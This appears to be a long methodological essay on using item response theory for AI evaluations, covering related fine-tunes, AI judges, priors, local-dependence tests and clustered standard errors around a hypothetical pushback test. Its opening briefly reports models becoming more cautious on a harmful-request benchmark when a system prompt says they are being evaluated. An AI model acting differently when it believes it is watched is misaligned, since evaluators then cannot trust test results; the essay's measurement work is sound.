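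A system prompt can change a model's θ substantially. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, this raised θ by a median of 1.69 when the prompt applied to every item, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is about 1. If all the respondents are one model under 30 different system prompts, θ therefore measures how strongly each prompt affects that model. This is useful to an operator choosing a prompt, but it doesn't show how the model compares with others.

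Having a model play different personas is an easy way to get many respondents. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes using 50 to 500 personas to select good questionnaire items, and its results mostly improved as the number of personas rose. With this method, θ describes the personas. If a model plays a stubborn professor as firm and an anxious student as pliable, θ will vary widely and in an orderly way, but the evaluator will still not know how firm the model is without a persona.

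Repeated runs of one model are the worst choice of respondents. Suppose the rows are 30 runs of one model, with a fresh conversation for every probe. Nothing connects the answers to probes 1 and 2 in run 7, so the evaluator could shuffle each probe's answers among the runs without making the table any worse. All 30 runs have the same true θ, and their totals differ only by chance. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that querying the same model again may reduce noise but does not add an independent respondent.

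### Fine-tunes and merges of one base model

Different models are not always independent respondents either. Developers make many models by training an existing one further (fine-tuning), averaging the weights of several (merging), or storing the weights at lower precision (quantization). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a family tree for 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Only six were trained from scratch, and the other 15 descend from them.

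Related models also behave more alike. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing a model's ancestry from its outputs, measures an average similarity of 0.166 between unrelated models, 0.276 between models of the same lineage, and 0.332 between fine-tunes and their own base models, though the last figure comes from only three pairs. Takayama and Shimizu found a similar pattern in answers to a multiple-choice test on government and politics. When they plotted estimated ability against average score, most models derived from Mistral fell on a separate curve because they did well on a different mix of questions.

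According to *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), treating related models as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and pulls them towards the families with the most members. In the extreme case, if all members of a tree answered identically, the 21 Llama-7B models would provide at most six independent rows. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so an evaluator who counted 21 would report standard errors that were too small by a factor of at least √(21/6), or about 1.9.

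When many of the tested models come from one family, a quirk of that family can look like a general trait. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen group. If all 36 did badly on one of the five templates in the pushback test, and no other model did, the eight probes that use that template would correlate strongly. An IRT model could then give those probes high discriminations, as if they were good measures of steadfastness, when they would actually be measuring whether a model is a Qwen.

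Hardy and colleagues deal with this by adding a term for the contributor, meaning the person or organisation that submitted the model. In simplified form, the trait of model i is

θ_i = β × log₁₀(size_i) + tuning effects + ζ_c + e_i

where ζ_c is a random amount common to every model from contributor c, and e_i is what remains. They applied this to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. In a separate breakdown of the scores, contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation, more than architecture (4%) or type of tuning (2%). After all of the study's adjustments together, about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% kept its place.

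For a pushback test, grouping models by base model seems better than grouping them by contributor, because several contributors can fine-tune the same base. An evaluator with few models can drop one family at a time and see how much the results change.

Related models are still worth testing, especially for behaviour that developers teach late in training. In Hardy and colleagues' results, the part of the score specific to an instruction-following benchmark hardly depended on model size but changed strongly and reliably with instruction tuning. Two fine-tunes of the same base model might well differ more in how they handle pushback than in what they know.

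### Running the test

Each probe should have its own conversation, because an assistant that can see it kept its position on four wordings of a scenario may keep it on the fifth just to be consistent. Takayama and Shimizu note that separate sessions let AI evaluators repeat a question without the respondent remembering it, which human testers can rarely do. One long conversation is reasonable for measuring behaviour over long conversations, but the whole conversation then counts as one observation.

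The evaluator also has to choose between one answer at temperature zero and several at a normal temperature. Temperature zero is less repeatable through a commercial interface than in theory. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one temperature-zero answer per probe from 192 models, then repeated some of the collection. On a benchmark scored by a stable classifier, the typical model's score changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where the automatic scorer compares an answer's wording to reference answers and applies a cut-off, it changed on 25%. Much of the TruthfulQA figure probably comes from small wording changes that move an answer across the cut-off.

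A single answer also discards information. An assistant that holds in 75% of runs and one that holds in 99% will usually both score 1 at temperature zero. With repeated runs, the evaluator can enter the proportion of holds, q, as a fractional response. The contribution of one probe to the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises becomes

q × log P + (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

where P is the model's probability of holding. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula. If q is 0.75 on a probe with a = 1, the best fit for that probe alone is θ − b = log 3, or 1.10, whereas a lone 1 only suggests that θ is somewhere above b.

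However, repeated runs of the same question should not count as separate probes. Entering 20 runs as 20 answers multiplies the apparent information by 20 and divides the calculated standard error by 4.5, even though the evaluator has asked only one question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) handles this with a parameter for the correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, which gives less weight to model-task pairs with many runs.

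It is less clear how many runs are enough. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares results from 5, 10 and 15 answers per question with results from 20. On all six benchmarks, the results get closer to the 20-answer results as the number of answers rises. But the smaller sets are subsets of the same 20 answers, so some convergence was guaranteed.

Evaluators should be careful about mixing the two formats. Takayama and Shimizu had data on 22 models from two leaderboards, one recording the probability each model gave to the correct option and the other only whether the model was right or wrong. The right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap disappeared when they converted the probabilities to right or wrong using each model's most likely option. In the pushback test, an assistant scored at temperature zero could likewise look steadier than an identical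 one scored on 20 runs.

The model behind a name can change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one service whose scored answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. They compare this with the 2.0% expected from resampling, but in their own repeat collection the typical service differed from itself on 25% of items on that benchmark, so the change looks much smaller than their comparison suggests. They also found two catalogue entries that agreed with each other slightly more than either agreed with itself, and were probably the same model under two names.

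Evaluators should request a dated version of the model where one exists, use the same hosting provider throughout, and record both. They should also put the probes in random order. If they ran the scenarios one after another over several weeks, a change in the model halfway through would look like a difference between scenarios, and if they ran one template at a time, the same change would look like sensitivity to wording.

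### When an AI judge scores the answers

Evaluators usually use another language model to judge whether the assistant kept its answer or gave way in a free-text reply. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose an assistant begins its replies on one scenario with "You raise a fair point" and then repeats its correct answer. A judge that mistakes the opening for a concession will probably do so on all five wordings, because the five replies are alike.

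If the assistant really held on all 40 probes and the judge has a one-in-eight chance of misreading each reply, the score drops by 5 points on average, whether the errors are independent or affect whole scenarios at a time. The standard deviation of the loss is 2.1 points with independent errors and 4.7 with scenario-wide ones. No testlet model can correct these errors afterwards, because five misread holds are recorded the same way in the table as five real failures.

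Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, turn IRT on the judge itself. The texts being judged take the place of the respondents, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the probes. Since judges often give ratings from 1 to 5, they use the graded response model, an extension of the two-parameter model to ordered ratings:

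P(rating of text j under prompt p is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of the text, α_p is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality under prompt p, and β_pk is the quality at which the probability of a rating of k or more is 0.5. The probability of exactly 4 is the probability of at least 4 minus the probability of 5. If α is 1 and a paraphrase of the prompt makes the judge stricter, raising the threshold for a 4 from 0 to 0.5, the same text with θ = 0.5 gets at least a 4 with probability 0.50 instead of 0.62.

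Choi and colleagues made three small changes to each judging prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks, and synonyms for a few words. They then calculated two numbers for each judge and criterion. The first measures how much the spread of quality within each rating varies between prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and they accept values up to 0.10. The second is reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and they accept values of at least 0.7.

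None of the seven judges passed on all 20 criteria. For the fluency of summaries, variation between prompts was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For images, Gemini 2.5 Flash's variation was at least 1.0 on every criterion. Clearer instructions reduced the variation in some cases. For the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned before rating. These are all older models, so current judges may do better.

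A judge can pass both checks and still be wrong. The graded response model also assumes local independence, so if a judge misreads a text in the same way under all four prompts, the model counts the error as part of the text's quality, θ_j. The image results suggest that this can happen on a large scale, since reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96 but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. A lenient judge can also distort the probes' response curves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adding a minimum probability of passing to each curve. By one common measure, this improved the fit on only one of eight benchmarks, HarmBench. They suggest that the judge passes some HarmBench answers regardless of content.

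The pushback test needs no judge if each reply ends in a fixed verdict line. Where a judge is unavoidable, people should check its scoring of a few replies from every scenario and every model family. A random sample of the same size could miss a scenario that the judge always scores wrongly.

### Dozens of models and thousands of probes

Human tests typically have far more people than questions, while AI evaluations have far more questions than systems. The two-parameter model still has to estimate a difficulty and a discrimination for every probe. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the estimates across 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic probes and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated answers under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered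 the true values.

The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones finished, but their rankings and probe parameters could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. This is a realistic worry because benchmark abilities can be skewed or bunched into groups, and including many relatives of one base model can easily create such a group.

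A small example shows how the estimate of a discrimination can go wrong. Suppose twelve models answer a probe with b = 0. The six with θ = −1 give way, and the six with θ = 1 hold. The probability of this exact pattern is 0.02 if the discrimination a is 1, 0.22 if it is 2, and 0.80 if it is 4. The fit keeps improving as a grows, so the best estimate is infinite.

With enough probes, such patterns appear by chance. If 12 models in a known order of steadiness answered 5,000 probes at random, with even odds on each answer, about 13 probes would still separate the bottom of the order from the top without exception. Anyone who then selected the most discriminating probes would select those 13.

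Stability checks don't always reveal when difficulty estimates depend on which models were used. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates difficulties from 12 models, removes each model in turn, and finds that the estimates barely change. But any two refits share 10 models, so their agreement is weak evidence that a different 12 models would give the same difficulties.

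The standard remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before any data come in. The fitting procedure then balances the prior against the answers, so an infinite discrimination is no longer the best estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on both parameters of each probe in what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far. It covers eight benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing harmless ones, and are truthful. After they dropped probes that every model passed or every model failed, 5,067 of 5,255 remained. Their later searches for common factors and unusual response patterns both depend on the parameter estimates.

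To test the priors, they randomly split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 probes with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, a top AdvBench probe with an estimated discrimination of 4 in one half would typically have an estimate of about 1.1 in the other, so most of its apparent discrimination was due to chance.

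I think the improvement is real, but the percentages somewhat overstate how much the priors helped. A prior strong enough to force every discrimination to 1 would score 100% on this test without giving the evaluator any information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most of the estimates did not change, which suggests their priors were much weaker than this. The random split also put related systems in both halves, so the probes might do worse on a family that was not in the calibration data.

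With a few dozen AI models, the one-parameter model may be the safer choice. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit the two-parameter model to 15 AI models with a penalty on extreme discriminations. The discriminations stayed reasonable, but the other parameters became inflated, with θ ranging from −15.9 to 11.1, and the fit never converged. The one-parameter fit converged and ranked the AI models in the same order as their raw scores.

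Even with 192 AI models as respondents, the choice of item response model is debatable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject the one-parameter model because it fails likelihood-ratio tests on all eight benchmarks, but it does better on seven of them under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily.

### How many respondents are enough

The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In the one-parameter model, one respondent's answer carries information P(1 − P) about the difficulty of a probe, which is at most 0.25. The standard error of a difficulty estimated from N independent models is therefore at least 2/√N:

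| Independent models | Smallest possible standard error of a difficulty |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

Takayama and Shimizu's simulations show the same square-root pattern for both difficulty and discrimination. They also found that recording probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers can partly replace extra models. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities gave slightly more precise probe estimates than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong answers. However, they set the noise in the simulated probabilities low, so the reduction in models needed could be smaller in practice.

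*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites the usual recommendation of at least 200 respondents for a stable two-parameter fit. Comparing whole rankings takes fewer respondents. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when checking whether two benchmarks agree. It uses 15, which gives a rank correlation a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, but a correlation of 0.4 could easily be chance.

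Adding more models barely improves the precision of any one assistant's θ estimate, because that precision depends mainly on the number of probes. By the same formula, 40 probes give a standard error of at least 0.32, even if all 40 are locally independent.

Public leaderboards can supply many respondents, but not necessarily independent ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 open models, enough for the answers to outweigh the priors, but those models come from only about nine families. The 0.06 in the table assumes 1,000 independent models, so it doesn't apply when the models are related.

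## Testing whether related probes are locally dependent

Before scoring each assistant's 40 answers, the evaluator needs to know how much the information from the five wordings of a scenario overlaps. To find out, the evaluator tests for local dependence, which is association between probes that θ does not account for.

### Two sources of dependence

The psychometricians Ida Marais and David Andrich distinguish two ways answers become locally dependent. In trait dependence, probes share something other than the measured trait that affects the answers. For example, the answers to five wordings of a question about ethanol's boiling point all depend on how well the assistant knows it. In response dependence, the answer to one probe changes the answer to the next, as when an assistant keeps its position just to be consistent.

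One way to model response dependence is to let the difficulty of the second probe depend on the first answer. The difficulty drops from b to b − d if the assistant held on the first probe and rises to b + d if the assistant gave way. For an assistant with θ = b and a shift of d = 1, the probability of holding on the second probe is 0.73 after a hold and 0.27 after giving way.

Putting each probe in a separate conversation removes response dependence. Trait dependence remains because the same system, with the same gaps in its knowledge, answers all five wordings. Scoring can reintroduce response dependence if an AI judge reads all five replies in one conversation and its first verdict influences the rest.

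In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b answer 14 questions about digital skills as each of 1,300 personas, with one question per request. They note that the answers were therefore independent given the persona's description. Local independence is a stronger condition because it requires the answers to be independent given only θ, a single number. A description might suggest someone who is good with phone apps but has never set up a printer, and θ can't express both.

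### Why dependence belongs to a group of respondents

Suppose all the assistants in a test have the same θ. Half of them know a fact well and hold on 90% of runs, whichever wording they get, and the other half hold on 50%. Each assistant answers every wording once, in a separate conversation. For any single assistant, the answers to two wordings are independent, like two tosses of the same biased coin.

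Across the group, the two wordings are not independent. The share of assistants that hold on both is (0.81 + 0.25) / 2, or 53%, while independence would give 0.7², or 49%. The correlation between the two wordings is 0.19. If every assistant in the group knew the fact well, the correlation would be zero.

Local dependence is therefore a property of a set of probes in a particular group of respondents. An evaluator can't test for it with one assistant, and a result from one group of assistants may not hold for another. Hardy and colleagues express this with a formula. Suppose respondents differ in some characteristic z that the fitted model leaves out, such as how strictly they follow formatting instructions. This adds a covariance between two probes of

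c₁ × c₂ × (variance of z)

where c₁ and c₂ are the effects of z on the two probes. The extra covariance disappears if either probe is unaffected by z, or if the respondents don't differ in z. It can also appear between two probes whose content has nothing in common.

### Yen's Q3

The most common measure of local dependence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. It takes three steps:

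1. Fit an IRT model and estimate θ for each respondent.
2. For each respondent and probe, subtract the predicted probability of holding from the actual answer. The difference is the residual.
3. For each pair of probes, correlate the residuals across respondents.

Suppose six assistants each answer two wordings of a question many times, and the evaluator records the proportion of runs on which each assistant held for each wording. A residual of 0.3 means that this proportion is 30 percentage points higher than the assistant's θ and the probe's difficulty predict.

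| Assistant | Residual, wording 1 | Residual, wording 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Both columns of residuals average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

Q3 = 0.38 / √(0.40 × 0.42) = 0.93

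Assistants that did better than predicted on one wording also did so on the other. But six assistants are only enough to illustrate the calculation. The pushback test has 780 pairs of probes, and with six assistants, about three pairs would reach a residual correlation of 0.93 by chance.

### How large a Q3 has to be

Q3 is usually slightly negative even when the probes are locally independent, because θ is estimated from the same answers being tested. In the one-parameter model, the estimate of θ makes the predicted total equal the actual total, so each respondent's residuals add up to zero. If an assistant does better than predicted on one probe, it has to do worse than predicted on the rest combined.

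The size of this effect follows from the variance of the sum. Suppose n probes have residuals with the same variance s² and the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Since the sum is always zero, so is its variance, which gives

r = −1 / (n − 1)

For 40 probes this is −0.03, which hardly matters, but for a seven-item scale it is −0.17. The documentation for Winsteps, a widely used Rasch program, gives Yen's own correction in *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, which is to add 1 / (n − 1) to each Q3.

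The adjusted Q3 corrects for the same effect by subtracting the average Q3 of all pairs in the test. In Song and Hong's study of 6,245 Korean adults, who answered two scales of seven questions each, no Q3 was above 0.20 before the adjustment. Afterward, two pairs on the computer scale were, at 0.223 and 0.213. If the average was close to −0.17, these pairs had unadjusted values of about 0.05. One pair consisted of two hardware-setup tasks and the other of two software-setup tasks, so overlap within each pair is plausible. Dropping one question from each pair did not change the main comparisons.

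The usual cut-off of 0.2 comes from *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017). In simulated tests without local dependence, the largest Q3 varied with the number of items and respondents, so no fixed value suited every test. The gap between the largest Q3 and the average Q3 was more stable, and a gap above 0.2 suggested dependence. The paper still recommended calculating a threshold for each data set. *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, a software guide, also treats any cut-off for the adjusted Q3 as a screening threshold that the analyst has to choose.

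Another reason not to rely on the 0.2 cutoff in AI evaluations is the small number of respondents. With 50 assistants, a correlation between unrelated residuals has a standard error of about 0.14, so roughly 8% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, or about 60 pairs in the pushback test.

Repeated runs can also raise the correlation. In the half-known fact example, it was 0.19 with one answer per wording. With 20 runs per wording, most of the noise averages out and the correlation rises to 0.82 for the same assistants and probes. A cut-off that suits single answers would therefore be much too low for averaged ones, and evaluators shouldn't compare Q3 values from a single-answer test with those from a test with repeated runs.

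A parametric bootstrap deals with both problems by estimating how Q3 is distributed when the probes are locally independent but everything else about the test is the same. The evaluator fits the IRT model, then uses the fitted parameters to simulate a new table of locally independent answers with the same number of assistants, probes and runs. The evaluator refits the model to this table, recalculates Q3 for every pair of probes, and repeats the process many times. The evaluator then flags a pair in the real data if its Q3 exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated values.

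With 780 pairs, this threshold would still flag about 39 by chance. To test for any dependence at all, the evaluator can compare the largest real Q3 with the largest Q3 from each simulated table. The simulation also assumes that the assistants are unrelated. If many are fine-tunes of one base model, chance correlations will be larger than in the simulation, and the threshold will be too low.

Of the pushback test's 780 pairs, 80 share a scenario, 140 share a template but not a scenario, and 560 share neither. Comparing the average Q3 of these groups can reveal dependence too weak to show in any single pair, because each average uses many pairs. The comparison also shows whether the dependence comes mainly from the scenarios or from the templates.

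### Pairwise tests and modification indices

In 1997, Wen-Hung Chen and David Thissen proposed another test, which compares counts instead of residuals. For each pair of probes, the evaluator counts how many assistants held on both, on only one, or on neither. The evaluator then uses the fitted model to calculate the expected count for each cell, multiplying the two probabilities at each value of θ and averaging over the distribution of θ.

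| | Held on both | Only wording 1 | Only wording 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 110 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected from the fitted model | 102 | 38 | 38 | 22 |

If the answers were unrelated, 98 assistants would hold on both. Accounting for the trait raises the expected number to 102, because some assistants are steadier than others, but the observed number is 110. Chen and Thissen's X² statistic sums (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells. Here it is 6.9, well above 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off.

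X² grows with the number of respondents, so a large value may reflect a large sample more than strong dependence. The same proportions would give an X² of 1.7 with 50 assistants, which is not significant, and 138 with 4,000. X² is also positive whether the two wordings agree more or less than expected, so the evaluator has to look at the counts to see which. Because the table pools assistants at every level of θ, a positive association among yielding assistants could cancel out a negative one among steady assistants.

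A modification index measures how much the fit would improve if the evaluator allowed the residuals of two probes to correlate. Ordinary models fix this correlation at zero. Hardy and colleagues show that the index needs only the slope U of the log-likelihood at zero and the information I about the new parameter, so there is no need to refit the model for every pair:

modification index = U² / I

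expected change = U / I

The expected change estimates the size and direction of the missing association. If U = 20 and I = 100, the index is 4, just past the 3.84 cut-off, and the expected change is 0.2. With ten times as many respondents, U and I would both be about ten times larger, so the index would rise to about 40 but the expected change would still be about 0.2. Evaluators should report both, since the index measures only how strong the evidence for the association is.

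A negative expected change means the model predicts more association than there is. In the pushback test, one likely cause would be a coding mistake, such as scoring "yes" as a hold on a reverse-keyed probe.

Modification indices do not identify the cause of a dependence. Hardy and colleagues point out that two probes might get a high index because they overlap in content or because respondents differ in something the model leaves out. Each index covers one pair of probes, so a single shared fact can produce ten separate warnings in a cluster of five. Hardy and colleagues also cite simulations in which the false-positive rate is about right with at least 200 respondents and no more than about 50 items. The pushback test has few enough probes, but many AI evaluations would have fewer than 200 models as respondents.

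### When one cluster takes over the fitted trait

All of these methods check for association beyond what the fitted trait explains, but the fitted trait may not be the one the evaluator intended. The fitting procedure finds the trait that best accounts for the correlations in the table. If the correlations within one cluster are much stronger than those in the rest of the test, that trait may be whatever the cluster's wordings have in common.

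Suppose a test has 15 probes, of which five are wordings of one scenario and ten are single probes about other scenarios. Steadiness gives every pair of probes a correlation of 0.1. The five wordings also depend on one fact, which raises the correlations among them to 0.8. If the evaluator knew each assistant's true steadiness, the residuals of any two wordings would have a correlation of

(0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.78

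In practice the evaluator has to estimate the trait. The single trait that fits best by least squares correlates about 0.89 with each of the five wordings and only 0.14 with each of the other probes. It implies a correlation of 0.89², or 0.79, between any two of the wordings, which explains the strong correlations in the cluster almost perfectly. No residual correlation in the test is then above 0.1, so the evaluator would conclude that the probes are locally independent and report a steadiness score that mostly measures knowledge of one fact.

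More probes from other scenarios make this less likely. With 35 of them instead of ten, the best single trait is a compromise, and the wordings' residuals still correlate at about 0.56, which Q3 would easily detect. The balanced design of the pushback test also helps. Its eight clusters are equally dependent, so a trait that fits one of them very well fits the other seven badly.

One warning sign of local dependence is a cluster whose wordings all have much higher discriminations than the other questions in the test. The evaluator can then refit the model with one wording per scenario. If the ranking of assistants changes a lot, the cluster was probably dominating the trait.

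Another remedy is to estimate θ without the probes under test. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) does this for each pair, using the respondent's other answers. In a cluster of five wordings, the other three would still influence θ, so the evaluator should leave out the whole cluster, both when fitting the model and when estimating θ.

### What researchers have found on AI benchmarks

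The published results on AI benchmarks seem to conflict. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted an IRT model to each of five benchmarks, with 3,467 to 4,680 models as respondents, and then calculated the adjusted Q3 between questions.

| Benchmark | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.8% | 0.1% |
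| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ARC (science questions) | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.1% | 0.6% |

With this many respondents, values above 0.20 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the affected questions share templates or topics, and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well overall.

However, the share of dependent pairs can be small even when every question is affected. If all n questions in a test belong to clusters of k versions, the share of pairs within a cluster is (k − 1) / (n − 1). ARC had 839 questions after filtering. If all of them came in clusters of five near-copies, only 0.5% of pairs would be within a cluster, which is less than the 1.1% that Li and colleagues found. In the 40-probe pushback test, clusters of the same size would make up 10% of pairs. So a figure of 1% doesn't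 show that dependence is negligible, and we can infer little from it about a test that an evaluator deliberately builds from paraphrases.

Hardy and colleagues applied modification indices to their leaderboard data, which cover six other benchmarks. Associations between questions persisted under every factor structure they tested, including structures with a separate factor for each benchmark. The structures mostly erred by underestimating how strongly questions from different benchmarks were associated. The clearest overestimate was of the association between IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that some training practices may help with one and hurt the other.

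Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in method. Hardy and colleagues tested whether residual associations differ from zero, and with thousands of respondents this test can detect even weak ones. Li and colleagues counted only associations above 0.20. Their scales also differ, because Hardy and colleagues correlated the continuous tendencies that they assume lie behind right or wrong answers, which gives larger values than correlating the answers themselves. If half of the models get each of two questions right, a correlation of 0.31 on the continuous scale corresponds to 0.20 between the answers.

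The questions differ as well. Li and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately, so they could not detect dependence between benchmarks caused by a habit that helps on one and hurts on another. They also removed questions whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1, which tends to remove groups of questions that measure something else. Hardy and colleagues combined six benchmarks with different formats, where differences in how models follow instructions or present answers can have a larger effect.

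Near-copies probably explain little of what Hardy and colleagues found. They repeatedly drew small random samples of questions from benchmarks with between 531 and 11,864 questions, so two versions of one question would rarely end up in the same sample. Broad differences between models are a more likely explanation. They would also help explain why a standard index of fit for the preferred structure fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A question's benchmark therefore explains only part of the association. In the pushback test, the evaluator should look for dependence between scenarios as well as within them.

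### Rubrics and the similarity of texts

Yazdani and colleagues studied the closest published parallel to a test with overlapping probes: rubrics, the lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade a reply. A criterion might be that a medical answer mentions a certain side effect. Each criterion corresponds to a probe, and the respondents are 48 replies that a language model wrote to the same prompt. The judge, GPT-5.5, saw one criterion at a time, so its earlier verdicts could not influence later ones. The criteria still apply to the same reply, and sometimes they cover nearly the same thing.

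For each prompt, Yazdani and colleagues fitted a model with one trait, the quality of the reply, and simulated ten tables of verdicts from it (a parametric bootstrap). Across four sets of rubrics, quality explained 73% to 85% of the mutual information between pairs of verdicts, a measure of how much knowing one verdict helps predict the other. The average Q3 was 0.045, compared with 0.061 in the simulated tables, where the verdicts were independent given quality.

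The usual formula gives a negative average, but the simulated average is positive because Yazdani and colleagues estimated each reply's quality without using the two criteria under test. When that estimate is too low, the reply tends to do better than predicted on both criteria, and when the estimate is too high, the reply tends to do worse on both. An evaluator who compared their Q3 values with zero would mistake this effect for local dependence.

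Yazdani and colleagues found no overall excess of criterion pairs with Q3 above the threshold, but they did find one among pairs with similar texts. They measured similarity by the words two criteria share, giving less weight to words that appear in most rubrics.

| Pairs of criteria | Flagged in the real verdicts | Flagged in the simulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar texts | 3.7% | 3.7% |
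| Most similar texts | 18.5% | 11.2% |

Even with independent verdicts, 11.2% of the most similar pairs exceeded the threshold, so dependence accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the 18.5%. This excess ranged from 3.4 points in one set of rubrics to 11.9 in another. The method could also miss dependence. With a separate model for each prompt, the estimated quality could reflect whatever most of the criteria have in common, as in the example of the 15 probes.

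Word overlap does not always predict dependence. In *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026) compared three measures of item similarity with the residual correlations between items on a 36-item questionnaire about romantic relationships, answered by 35,278 people. (This is separate work from Huang and Zhang's pushback study.) Similarity ratings by Claude Sonnet 4 had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the residual correlations, while two standard measures of word overlap had rank correlations of −0.10 and 0.06.

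The difference from the rubrics may come from vocabulary. Criteria for one medical prompt share specific words, such as the name of a drug, when they require the same thing. Items in a relationship questionnaire nearly all contain words like "I" and "partner". Claude rated "I am nervous when partners get too close to me" as fairly similar in form to an item about frustration with a partner who isn't around enough, but quite different in meaning.

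The 0.50 may reflect more than wording, though. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety about relationships and avoidance of closeness, but Huang and colleagues fitted a model with only one. The residuals would contain much of the other trait, and Claude may have been detecting which items measure which trait.

Similarity ratings add little for wordings of one scenario, because the evaluator already knows that the texts are alike. They are more useful between scenarios, because two of the eight might rely on the same fact without the evaluator noticing. For example, one question might be about the boiling point of ethanol and another about how distillation separates it from water. A language model could pick out such pairs in advance, and the evaluator could then replace one of the scenarios or check the Q3 values between them.

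## What dependence costs, and simple ways to score a cluster

Before fitting a new model, an evaluator who finds local dependence within the scenarios can estimate roughly how much it reduces the precision of the scores. The calculation comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

### The design effect for one assistant

Suppose an assistant holds on 28 of the 40 probes, a rate of 70%. If the 40 answers were independent, the standard error of this rate would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 0.072.

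Now let ρ be the correlation between two answers from the same cluster, and m the number of probes per cluster. Clustering multiplies the variance of the rate by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives Kish's formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five wordings and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 40 probes give as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error rises to √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 0.102, and the usual 95% interval widens from 56–84% to 50–90%.

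Extra wordings recover little of this loss. Twenty wordings of each scenario would make 160 probes, equivalent to about 28 independent ones. However many wordings were added, the equivalent number could not exceed 8 / 0.25, or 32.

This ρ comes from one assistant's answers, so a scenario that is hard for every assistant raises it. Q3 leaves out such shared difficulty, so an evaluator can't use a Q3 value in the formula.

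*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that using the effective number of probes in a binomial formula is only an approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a more direct method to AI evaluation, the clustered standard error, which social scientists already used. It needs no separate estimate of ρ. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each answer and adds up the differences within each cluster. With D_c for the sum in cluster c and n for the number of probes,

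clustered standard error = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D₈²) / n

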